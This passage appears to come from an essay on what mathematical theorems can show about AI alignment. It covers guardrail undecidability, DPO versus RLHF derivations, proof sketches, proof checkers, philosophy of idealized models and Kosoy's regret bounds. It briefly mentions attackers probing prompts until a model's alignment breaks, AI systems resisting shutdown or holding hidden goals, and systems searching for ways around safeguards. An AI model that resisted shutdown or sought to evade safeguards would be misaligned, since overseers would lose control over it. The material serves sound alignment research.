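Some impossibility results hold regardless of how much communication or computation is available. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that inspects a program before an AI agent may run it. The guardrail is *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous ones. If danger depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, no algorithm can be both sound and complete, because it would have to solve a problem known to be undecidable. A finite blacklist is not even sound, since infinitely many programs behave in the same dangerous way.

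A guardrail can still be sound if it is allowed to block some harmless programs. Blocking every program would be sound, but a more useful guardrail could run only programs from an approved list, or only those that cannot reach the network and must stop after a fixed time. The Bayesian guardrail can also block harmless actions, because it refuses any action that is dangerous according to a plausible theory. The theorem does not address the practical question of how much useful work such a guardrail would block.

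A worst-case impossibility theorem shows that no method can be guaranteed to succeed in every case the theorem's assumptions allow. A developer may still succeed in the cases that arise in practice, exploit structure that isn't among those assumptions, or settle for a weaker goal. For example, developers can avoid the lower bound on distortion by collecting more comparisons from each user. Nayebi's results are likewise most useful as reasons to shorten the list of objectives and to stop relying on random tests to find rare failures.

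Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, consider undecidability results important but hard to apply to real models. They instead use a limit on predicting how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a forbidden request. In their framework, the best achievable bound on mistakes equals a quantity called Littlestone's dimension. Under a standard assumption about hard logic problems, no efficient algorithm can approximate this quantity to within a constant factor. They argue that this partly protects the model, because attackers who cannot see the safe responses cannot predict how to break its alignment either.

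Cryptographers would not accept this as security, because an efficient algorithm may fail on some inputs and still work on nearly all those that come up. They require problems that are hard for randomly chosen keys. An attacker also doesn't need to calculate the dimension, since they can try prompts until one works without predicting anything.

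## What do derivations, proof sketches and machine-checked proofs add?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular alternative to RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* by rewriting the RLHF objective so that developers can train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The algebra is correct, but models trained with DPO often behave differently from models trained with RLHF.

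### The derivation of DPO

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. (β is now the weight of this penalty, not the temperature of human choices.) If the policy can be any probability distribution over answers, the best one is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of answer y to some prompt and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy because the objective for any policy π equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π is π*.

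Z is a sum over all possible answers, which is far too many to calculate. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by solving for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. The probability that people prefer one answer to another then depends only on π* and the reference policy. DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

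Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and people prefer A 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, so the best policy gives A 88 percent of the time. DPO converges to the same policy, because 0.5 × log 7.4 is 1, the reward difference that corresponds to the 73 percent preference.

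The derivation assumes an exact optimum over all possible policies. It doesn't describe the policies that training passes through on the way, or the best policy that a particular network can represent. It also assumes that the comparisons cover the answers the model might give. Suppose there is a third answer, C, which the reference policy gives 1 percent of the time, and that nobody ever compares it with A or B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, so it is the same for these two policies:

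| | A | B | C | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that leaves C alone | 87% | 12% | 1% | 0.3 |
| Policy that nearly always gives C | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% | 4.5 |

RLHF calculates its penalty on the policy's own answers, so it would heavily penalize the second policy, whereas DPO has no such term.

### Where DPO and RLHF differ

Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but DPO did better in their own experiments. Its summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for RLHF, so at least one of the methods had not reached the optimum.

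Later comparisons mostly favoured *online* training, in which the model keeps generating new answers, over *offline* training on a fixed dataset, as in standard DPO. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same loss, a relative of DPO's. For online training, a preference model trained on the offline dataset ranked the current policy's answers. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at equal KL divergence.

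Tang and colleagues tested coverage, which seems the obvious explanation, by shuffling all the data from the online run and giving them to the offline learner. These data reproduce the online run exactly if they are kept in their original order. Shuffling left their coverage unchanged, but they helped little, except on one dataset. The researchers also trained offline on answers from the much stronger online policies. According to existing theory, this should produce a policy better than the source of the data, but the result was only slightly better than the starting model. They conjecture that the theory fails because it assumes that the source gives every possible answer a nonzero probability.

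A DPO-trained model can also give the preferred answers less often than before training. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, and this can happen while both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

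Razin and colleagues explained this with a theory that treats the model's internal representations of text as freely adjustable, which they are not. Despite this simplification, the theory led to a score for how similar the model's representations of two answers are. The score identified the comparisons that did the most damage, and removing them prevented the loss of refusals.

DPO can lower a policy's average reward even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which a policy starts by giving three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, equally often. The policy has one adjustable parameter, and raising it makes the first answer more common and the second rarer. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the parameter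 because people prefer the first to the third. This also makes the second answer, which is the best, rarer. With a penalty weight of 2, the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. RLHF with accurately learned rewards would instead lower the parameter and raise the average reward to 2.13.

Whether RLHF or DPO performs better depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and exact optimization, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimum. If only the policy can't, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model can't, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If neither can, either method may do better. With limited data, RLHF can need far fewer comparisons than DPO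 when only a few of many features determine the reward.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalence theorem to investigate why online RLHF often works better than offline training. The paper proves that the two give the same result if optimization is exact and the reward model and policy can express the same rewards. RLHF's advantage seemed odd because training a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons. Experiments on summarization counted against several explanations, including better regularization and a computational benefit from fresh samples. The explanation that held up best is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so RLHF can learn a simple judge first and then search only among policies that are optimal for simple judges. The theorem was useful because a gap in practice meant that one of its assumptions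 had failed, and the researchers could test the assumptions one at a time.

Fresh samples may not be necessary. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) matched online results with offline data by changing how the loss treats each token and regularly updating the reference model. This worked when the starting model already gave the data a high enough probability. Tang and colleagues had also found that offline training improved with data close to the starting policy. Liu and colleagues explain their result by how people misjudge probabilities, but they assume that people misjudge a model's answers the way they misjudge gambles.

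Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if RLHF's best policy favours the answers that people prefer. That condition can fail. If the reference policy gives A 1 percent of the time and B 99 percent, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and β is 1, then RLHF's best policy gives A only 2.7 percent of the time. But if people choose A in 73 percent of comparisons, DPO has the same optimum, so the objectives are equivalent even though the condition fails.

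The proof that equivalence fails wrongly assumes that making A more probable always lowers the loss, which is true only if A wins every recorded comparison. When A does win every comparison, DPO differs from RLHF however good the reference policy is. The two halves of the theorem make different assumptions about the data, and neither needs the condition on the reference policy. Yang and colleagues are right, though, that a bad reference policy can leave RLHF itself favouring the worse answer, so proving that DPO is equivalent to RLHF would not show that DPO is safe.

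### What a proof sketch leaves out

Many papers give a proof sketch instead of a full proof, or alongside one. How much a sketch supports the theorem depends on what it leaves out.

Some proof sketches omit only routine steps. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for every reward function, some policy expresses the same preferences through its log-ratio to the reference policy. Their sketch subtracts β log Z from the reward, which leaves β times the log-ratio for the optimal policy. The subtraction shifts the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so preferences between answers don't change. Readers can fill in the rest in a few lines, and the full proof is in an appendix. The theorem does not imply that the network being trained can represent that policy, and in Gopalan and colleagues' example it cannot.

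An argument that skips a hard step is more worrying. Yang and colleagues propose adding a term to the RLHF objective that favours preferred answers, and they prove that a large enough weight on this term guarantees a policy that favours them. The exact equation for the optimum contains the reciprocals of the new policy's probabilities. The proof replaces these with the reciprocals of the reference policy's probabilities, first as an approximation and then as an equality. Yang and colleagues justify the approximation separately, but their guarantee does not include an error term for it.

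That error can be large when the reference policy is bad, which is when the method is needed. If the reference policy gives answer A 1 percent of the time and answer B 99 percent, the reciprocals of those probabilities add up to about 101, compared with 4 for a policy that gives each answer half the time. With β and the reward difference both equal to 1, the theorem implies that a weight of 0.036 is enough to make A the more common answer. But a policy that gives A only about 5 percent of the time also satisfies the exact equation at that weight. The hard part of the proof would be bounding the difference between the two equations.

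In other cases, a paper labels a heuristic argument as a proof. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state a theorem, credited to Song and colleagues, that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every policy's answers, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's answers. In their three-sentence "proof sketch", they say that offline methods cannot explore and online methods can. A proof would have to construct a case in which DPO fails without full coverage, and bound the error of the online method. Exploration alone does not give that bound, because the reward model that scores the new answers was trained on the same fixed comparisons.

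The theorem may be sound, and Gopalan and colleagues mention that Song and colleagues constructed a counterexample. But Raheja and Pochhi's sketch gives no independent reason to believe the theorem. They also use it to explain why RLHF beats DPO when the data lack diversity, but the shuffled-data experiment suggests that coverage is at most part of the explanation.

### Mathiness

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticize *mathiness*, the economist Paul Romer's term, which they use for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they are related. Vague definitions then hide problems in the theory, and equations make weak arguments look deep. One common form is the *spurious theorem*, which lends authority to an experiment without supporting its main claim. Their example is the convergence theorem in the paper that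 introduced Adam, a widely used optimizer. The theorem covered convex problems, although the paper was mainly about non-convex ones, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague's advice to add equations to a paper because they impress reviewers.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that when the preference model is slightly wrong, DPO's loss of reward is at least proportional to the size of the error, while the loss for RLHF with a large enough reward model is at most proportional to the square of the error. For an application with an error of 0.08, it then compares a gap of "Ω(0.08)" with one of "O(0.006)" and favours RLHF. But this notation omits constant factors, which are unknown here. If the constant were 0.01 for DPO and 10 for RLHF, the figures would be 0.0008 and 0.06, and the comparison would favour DPO. The theorem therefore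 supports favouring RLHF as the error approaches zero, but not at an error of 0.08.

One reply to the complaint is that informal arguments guide research long before anyone can prove much. Adam worked well in practice despite its faulty proof, and Razin and colleagues' remedy came from a model of training that nobody takes literally. Lipton and Steinhardt accept speculation as long as authors label it. They praise the paper on dropout, a regularization technique, for confining a long comparison with sexual reproduction to a section called "Motivation". This standard seems right, because readers can use a labelled hunch to choose the next experiment but may think no experiment is needed if it is presented as a theorem.

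### Heuristic arguments as estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to make heuristic arguments more rigorous. A heuristic argument here is a calculation that relies on unproved assumptions, typically that quantities with no known connection are independent. ARC wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would fail catastrophically, even when such failures are too rare to show up in any test.

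ARC illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 530 have an even number. Extrapolating from the sample gives an estimate of 53 percent. A heuristic estimate instead gives each number a 50 percent chance and assumes that checking one reveals nothing about the others. The 1,000 checks then raise the expected total by only 30, so the estimate is 50.000003 percent. The true share is very close to half, so the heuristic estimate is much more accurate.

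Such an estimate could also be badly wrong if the numbers were connected in some way that nobody had noticed. ARC's working hypothesis is that every failure of this kind has a structural reason, which someone could find and feed into the estimate. ARC sets a standard for the estimator instead of trying to prove each assumption. This standard, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any network architecture, some method that works from the weights should do at least as well, on average over random weights, as running the network on sampled inputs. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

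Training adds structure that random networks lack, and that structure could make trained networks dangerous. In an overview, one ARC researcher writes that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure a "huge red flag". The team plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Work on realistic inputs has barely begun, and nobody has turned the hope of detecting good behaviour "for the wrong reasons" into a precise conjecture. The programme has produced a result about random networks, but it cannot yet estimate the risk from a deployed model.

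### What a proof checker certifies

A *proof assistant* such as Lean removes doubts about missing steps. Someone writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. It would have rejected Yang and colleagues' change from "approximately equal" to "equal", and would have required them to choose one definition of the dataset for both halves of their equivalence theorem.

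A proof checker verifies that the conclusion follows from the formally stated assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe a trained model. Someone could formalize the DPO derivation for a finite set of answers and unrestricted policies, and the checker would accept it. The proof would still be valid if a developer's DPO run cut a model's refusal rate by more than half.

A definition may also fail to capture what its author meant, and if the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Checking the proof also does not show whether the theorem covers a given experiment. For example, a machine-checked version of Kang's theorem on greedy alignment would still not apply to Kang's simulation, which violates the theorem's margin assumption. Readers can skip the steps of a checked proof, but they still need to read the definitions and assumptions closely.

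AI systems are making such proofs much easier to produce. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, present a system of 23 specialized agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, with an emphasis on machine learning theory. They estimated in March 2026 that getting from a strong idea to a solid theory manuscript often took about 1,000 prompts, and they aim for at most ten human interventions. The system checks that the required files exist and are consistent, but they state that it cannot certify scientific correctness. They also found that the theory and experiment agents should share little, because agents that shared too much too early settled on the same framing and had the same blind spots. This would make any agreement between theorem and experiment less convincing.

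When proofs took months to write, including one in a paper was at least weak evidence that someone had thought hard about the assumptions. That evidence disappears if an AI system can try hundreds of sets of assumptions and keep the one that favours the authors' method. It is not yet clear how far this has changed published papers, but the comparison of DPO with RLHF shows how easy such selection would be. Shi and colleagues report the cases that favour each method. Someone promoting DPO could publish only the theorem in which the reward model falls short, and someone promoting RLHF could publish only the one in which the policy does. Both theorems would pass a proof checker, but a developer would still have to run experiments to find out which network falls short.

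## When does a model with false assumptions count as evidence?

People can agree that a theorem is correct and still disagree about what to infer from it, because some of its assumptions are false for the system they care about. The same problem arises in other sciences when physicists assume frictionless planes, biologists assume infinite populations and economists assume perfectly informed buyers. Philosophers of science have proposed several accounts of when to believe results based on such assumptions, and these accounts lead to different conclusions about alignment theorems.

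The weak-to-strong theorem implies that a student model improves on its teacher by at least the misfit between them, if the student can represent the truth and the functions it can represent form a convex set.

### Restoring what a model leaves out

In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), the philosopher Ernan McMullin defended simplifications that scientists can later undo, as when Galileo ignored air resistance. On this view, a simplified model is more credible if adding back what it omits brings its predictions closer to the measurements. The corrections have to follow from the model's description of the system, since anyone can improve a fit by adding arbitrary terms.

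One of McMullin's examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which an electron circles a nucleus that stays still, as if it were infinitely heavy. The model implies that certain frequencies of light from ionized helium are exactly 4 times the corresponding ones from hydrogen. When Alfred Fowler pointed out that the measured ratio was 4.0016, Bohr let the nucleus move. A helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus and so moves less, and the corrected model gave a ratio of 4.0016.

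The example also shows a problem with the account, which is that a model can improve with each correction and still be wrong about the mechanism. Electrons do not travel in orbits, yet Arnold Sommerfeld added elliptical orbits and relativity to Bohr's model and obtained the correct fine structure of hydrogen's energy levels. He did this without knowing about electron spin, which is part of the modern explanation.

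Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) argue in *Deidealization* that idealizations are rarely easy to reverse, because models are inflexible and removing a false assumption may mean building a different model. The debate theorems are an example. Theorists replaced the assumption of unlimited computing power, but each replacement needed a new protocol and a new proof. Nobody has shown that the newer theorems predict real debates any better.

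### Approximations and other systems

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, distinguishes approximations from idealizations, though people often call both idealizations. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization, in Norton's sense, is a different system, real or imaginary, with some properties that resemble those of the real one. "A stone dropped in air falls at a speed of gt" is an approximation, and one can calculate its error from the air resistance. A stone falling in a vacuum is an idealization. The choice between the two makes no difference in this case, because the stone in the vacuum falls at exactly gt.

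When theorists take something to infinity, the result can differ from the result for a very large finite case. Suppose a solid shaped like a rugby ball, with a radius of 1 at its waist, is stretched lengthwise. As it gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. If it were infinitely long, it would be a cylinder of radius 1, which has a ratio of 2. Someone who used the cylinder to estimate the ratio for very long rugby balls would be wrong by about 15 percent, and the error would stay near 15 percent even if the balls were longer still.

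Many theorems about alignment methods concern unlimited data, exact optimization or perfect play. Norton's distinction gives a reason to ask whether a system close to the ideal behaves almost like it. Answering that requires a bound on the error, which the distinction does not supply. Researchers often study the ideal system precisely because they cannot calculate the error for the real one.

### Keeping only the causes that matter

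Some idealizations are meant to be permanent. Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, contrasts Galilean idealization with *minimalist* idealization, in which a model contains only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, which represents atoms as points on a grid, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. Real magnets are far more complicated, but the model accounts for their sudden loss of magnetism above a certain temperature. On the minimalist view, more detail would only obscure the explanation.

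This justification depends on knowing that the false parts of the model are irrelevant to the result. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) argues that idealized models usually cannot be divided into an accurate part that produces the result and an inaccurate part that distorts only what is irrelevant. The weak-to-strong proof illustrates this problem. Its central step depends on convexity, so nobody can dismiss that assumption as a harmless distortion and keep the rest of the argument.

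### Agreement among false models

To find out which assumptions matter, the population biologist Richard Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications (*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, 1966). He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and he called a result a *robust theorem* if the different models lead to similar results.

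Levins's example is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. One model has two possible environments and gives every type of organism a fitness curve of the same shape. Another allows a continuum of environments and fixes only the total fitness a population can distribute among them. Both ignore genetics, so a third model includes a gene with two variants. All three support the claim. By contrast, the standard equation for population growth implies that species that multiply faster have smaller populations on average, but adding a term for deaths from predators can reverse this. Levins therefore declined to assert the original result as a biological fact.

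Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through a case with more mathematics. In the simplest model of predators and prey, prey multiply at rate r, predators die at rate m, each predator catches prey at rate a, and b is the number of new predators per prey caught. Averaged over the populations' cycles,

prey = m/(ab), predators = r/a

A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it increases the prey and reduces the predators. Suppose a and b are both 0.1, and the pesticide lowers r from 1 to 0.8 and raises m from 0.5 to 0.7. The average number of prey rises from 50 to 70, and the average number of predators falls from 10 to 8. If the land can support only 200 prey, the model's endless regular cycles disappear, but the prey still increase from 50 to 70 and the predators fall from 7.5 to 5.2. The pesticide also increases the prey and reduces the predators in a model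 that limits how much each predator can eat. This result is called the Volterra principle, and Weisberg attributes it to a structure that the models share, in which the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, replied that agreement among models proves little unless there is reason to think at least one of them is true. If all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, a shared result may reflect only what the models have in common. For example, all models in which natural selection is the only force on a population also imply that the population is infinite, though no real population is infinite.

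Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that a false model can have true parts. They distinguish *substantial* assumptions, which describe the mechanism of interest, from *tractability* assumptions, which only make the mathematics possible. Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region includes cheap transport and economies of scale as part of the mechanism. It also assumes that goods melt away in transit like icebergs, which avoids having to model a transport industry. Later economists replaced this assumption with costs proportional to distance, changed the assumed preferences of consumers, and still found clustering. Kuorikoski and colleagues conclude that anyone who already finds the mechanism plausible should become more confident in the result, because it does not depend on the iceberg assumption.

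In *Buyer beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argue that robustness analysis is a method of discovery rather than confirmation. They argue that some false assumptions always remain, and that the models are rarely independent because modellers draw on the same mathematical tools. Odenbaugh later posed a dilemma in *Robustness Redux*. If the assumption that replaces a false one is true, modellers could have used it from the start. If it is another idealization, the original worry remains.

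Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that every model makes false assumptions, so a standard that requires removing all of them would rule out every model. They accept that robustness analysis cannot replace data and is worthwhile only if the core assumptions are reasonably realistic. The dilemma also seems to prove less than Odenbaugh suggests, because replacing one false assumption with another can show that the first was not responsible for the result. Orzack and Sober's objection still holds for the false assumptions that every version of the model shares, since these replacements don't test them.

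### Credible worlds and open formulas

The economist Robert Sugden thinks of models as imaginary worlds that could be real. He often uses the example of Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which two kinds of coin represent two groups of residents. Each coin moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even when the rule allows coins to stay in mixed neighbourhoods, the board usually ends up highly segregated. Sugden treats the board as something like another city, so using it to draw conclusions about Chicago resembles using Boston to do so. The inference is stronger the more credible the imaginary city is.

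It is hard to say how credible an imaginary world has to be. Sugden does not think robustness analysis can help, because comparing models with one another cannot justify an inference from models to the world. In *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009) argue that he reaches this conclusion because he takes models too literally as substitute systems. They regard modelling as a way of reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, and robustness analysis as a way to check how reliable that reasoning is.

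Alexandrova asks less of models, treating them as *open formulas*, or templates for hypotheses. A template becomes a definite claim about the world only when someone fills in the causes, and the claim must then be tested. Her main example is the US government's 1994 radio spectrum auction. Game theorists helped to design it, but their theorems did not cover an auction of so many related licences to real companies. The designers used the theorems to find features worth trying, and laboratory experiments to help find which of them worked together. The chi-squared penalty has a similar history in alignment, since researchers got the idea from a loose bound and used experiments to find where it helped.

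Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that if a model should be judged only by testing its predictions, it is hard to explain why anyone should care beforehand whether its assumptions are realistic. A prediction derived from the assumption that cats are remote-controlled robots from Mars would be as worth testing as any other.

Economists also defend theorems whose conclusions are false in practice. Under certain conditions, several types of auction raise the same revenue on average, but the result fails if bidders' information is correlated, as it often is. Economists can still use the theorem as a baseline, because a difference in average revenue implies that at least one of the conditions has failed. Swamy and colleagues used the equivalence of online and offline training in the same way.

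### Where the accounts disagree about weak-to-strong generalization

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the weak-to-strong theorem from squared error to many other losses. Levins would count this as evidence that the gain does not depend on how one measures error. Orzack and Sober could correctly reply that every version still needs a student that can come close to representing the truth, as the example of the three paraphrases showed.

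McMullin would relax that assumption and see whether the predictions improve. As an earlier example showed, even a small departure from it can raise the limit on the student's error above the teacher's error. The corrected theorem then no longer implies that the student outperforms the teacher, and it is so loose that it would be consistent with a wide range of measurements. In Norton's terms, the original theorem is a useful approximation for students that can represent the truth almost exactly, but for other students it describes a different system.

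A minimalist could say that the theorem isolates the one cause that matters, the student's inability to copy its teacher's mistakes. Rice would object that the same inability can prevent the student from copying what the teacher gets right, and that only the assumptions about the student distinguish the two cases. On Sugden's account, the convex case is unusually credible because developers do sometimes train only a linear last layer. Readers still have to judge whether that case resembles training a whole network closely enough.

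Alexandrova would want developers to check that the gain matches the misfit on the kind of task they care about, but nobody can mark the tasks that matter most here, so the check is impossible on them. This is where she disagrees most sharply with Kuorikoski and colleagues, who think robustness analysis is most useful when a direct test is unavailable. Alexandrova would say that without such a test the theorem remains a hypothesis. Her caution seems justified here, because every version of the theorem shares the untestable assumption.

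### How far should a proof raise confidence?

Bayes's theorem makes it possible to put numbers on part of this dispute. The odds that a method works, given that someone has proved a theorem in its favour, are

odds after = odds before × P(proof | method works) / P(proof | method fails)

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 proposed methods work. Theorists try to prove, from a standard set of assumptions, that each method works, and they succeed for 120 of those 200. A method that fails can have such a proof only if the assumptions are false of the real system. Suppose that they are false for 30 percent of the 800 failing methods, and that theorists find proofs for half of these, which adds another 120. A method with a proof then has a 50 percent chance of working, up from 20 percent.

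These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the assumptions:

| Failing methods for which the assumptions are false | Failing methods with a proof | Chance that a method with a proof works |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 94% |
| 30% | 120 | 50% |
| 100% | 400 | 23% |

In the last row, theorists can prove the theorem for failing methods almost as often as for working ones, so a proof is very weak evidence that a method works, even though every theorem is correct.

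Suppose theorists who fail to find a proof can try again with different assumptions, and each attempt in the middle row has the same chance of success as before, independently of the others. After five attempts, a method with a proof has a 31 percent chance of working. After ten, nearly all the working methods have a proof, but so do about 640 of the failing ones, and the chance falls to 24 percent. A reader who sees only the published proof cannot tell how many attempts there were. Theorists can reduce this problem by fixing their assumptions in advance, or by reporting the other methods to which the same proof applies.

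Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their assumptions fail independently. Suppose theorists look for a second proof, from different assumptions, for each of the 240 methods that got a proof on the first attempt. If the two sets of assumptions fail independently, 72 working methods and 18 failing ones will have both proofs, so a method with both has an 80 percent chance of working. If the two sets share the false assumption, theorists will find a second proof for 60 of the 120 failing methods, and the chance is only 55 percent. Levins's advice is therefore sound if the false assumptions are independent, and Orzack and Sober's objection applies if they are not.

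An experiment can easily count for more than another proof. Suppose a theorem implies a measurable effect that occurs with 90 percent of working methods and 20 percent of failing ones. Observing the effect would raise the chance that the method works from 50 to 82 percent. Even after ten attempts at a proof, it would raise the chance from 24 to 58 percent. A prediction that is equally likely to come true whether or not the method works would leave the chance unchanged, however precisely it matched the data.

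Some philosophers doubt that a proof can be evidence in this sense. A perfectly logical reasoner would know every theorem in advance, so news of a proof could not change that reasoner's beliefs. McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a version of this objection against robustness analysis in 2025. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that real researchers do not know in advance what follows from what. If they derive a result without an assumption they had thought necessary, it is reasonable for them to put more weight on the remaining ones. (The calculation above avoids the difficulty by treating the appearance of a proof as an ordinary event, which is more common for some methods than for others.)

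Lehtinen accepts that this increase is not yet empirical support. It becomes relevant to the world if the same core assumptions also imply something that researchers have measured. This can mislead if the measured effect and the predicted one depend on different assumptions. For instance, a theorem might predict both that a method is safe and that it needs less data than its rivals. If only the safety prediction requires realizability, confirming the data prediction would be poor evidence that the method is safe.

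### Regret bounds as a route to safety

Alignment researchers have had a similar dispute. Vanessa Kosoy hopes to prove that an AI system will have low regret on an objective chosen so that low regret implies safety. For example, if the system would lose enough reward by resisting shutdown, a strong regret bound would rule out that behavior.

Future systems may not use the algorithms in Kosoy's proofs. She responds that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the long run, relative to some natural prior over environments. If she is right, deep learning algorithms already satisfy such a bound, although nobody knows the right prior or how quickly the regret vanishes.

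This claim is weaker than it sounds. Without the word "natural" it would be almost empty, since a program that always presses the left button has no regret under a prior that makes the left button best everywhere. The long run can also be very long, since a learner that makes only mistakes for a trillion steps and none afterwards has an average regret that approaches zero. Kosoy's argument is a good reason to expect that useful theorems about deep learning exist, but a developer can't use it to draw conclusions about a particular system until someone has found the prior and the rate at which average regret falls.

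A learner with vanishing regret can also cause disasters while it is learning. Most regret bounds assume either that the learner can start again or that it can recover from any mistake. Kosoy has worked on removing this assumption. In one of her proposals, the system hands control to a person in unfamiliar situations, and the theorem assumes that the person avoids irreversible mistakes and sometimes acts optimally. A later proposal assumes only that people judge well how likely they are to fail soon. If a person has at most a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in the next hour, and the system picks the best of five courses of action that the person might have taken, the risk of disaster in that hour is at most 5 percent. The guarantee for best-of-n sampling multiplies the risk by n in the same way.

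Kosoy describes her strategy as making as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, provided some of the core difficulty remains, and then relaxing them. This resembles the approach McMullin describes, but Kosoy is relaxing assumptions before any system exists whose behaviour could show whether the theory is improving.

One critic suspects that Kosoy's learners leave out the core difficulty. These learners are roughly Bayesian. They update the probabilities of a list of hypotheses, and nothing in that process could acquire goals of its own. The critic expects that a system able to invent new scientific ideas would have to pursue goals while it learns, and that nobody could prove a regret bound for it without dealing with those goals directly. This objection does not invalidate Kosoy's approach, because a strong enough bound for such a system would exclude any hidden goal that substantially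 lowered the reward. But it is a reason not to treat proofs about simpler learners as evidence about more capable ones, since those proofs may all assume that the learning process has no goals of its own, which makes the problem easy.

Realizability is a problem here too, because a complete hypothesis about the world would have to include the computer running the learner. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* partly for this reason. Each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so it can predict some things and leave others open. The true world then only has to fit one of these partial descriptions, which is a much weaker requirement, although working with such sets may take too much computing power in practice.

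### Newtonian proofs and omitted variables

A participant in an online discussion of AI safety theorems suggested that a proof that some software is corrigible in a Newtonian world could be strong evidence that it is corrigible in our quantum one. This kind of inference would be right for many properties. Newtonian mechanics closely approximates the behavior of large, slow objects, and physicists can calculate its error, so an engineer can trust a Newtonian proof that a bridge will stand.

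Suppose someone proved that no efficient program on a classical computer could factor large numbers. The proof would not protect an RSA key from a large quantum computer, which could factor them efficiently. Engineers can ignore quantum effects when designing a bridge, but those effects are decisive for the key because an attacker can deliberately exploit them. The same problem arises for a proof about an AI system if the system, or someone using it, is searching for ways around the safeguards. How close the proof's assumptions are to the truth then matters less than whether that search can exploit the difference.

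The same participant would be comfortable switching on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) was true, even without a proof. The example is persuasive because mathematicians have checked the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18 and have other reasons to believe it. A theorem of the form "if X, then this system is safe" is useful to the extent that people are more confident in X than they were in the safety of the system. People have no comparable reason for confidence in many of the assumptions in alignment theorems.

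Another participant warned that variables missing from a theorem may dominate the outcome. In the participant's story, a team uses differential equations to prove that training will produce a corrigible system, and a proof checker accepts the proof. But the equations describe continuous change, while real training takes steps of finite size. At a point where training could lead to either of two outcomes, these steps send the system toward the wrong one, and it becomes dangerous.

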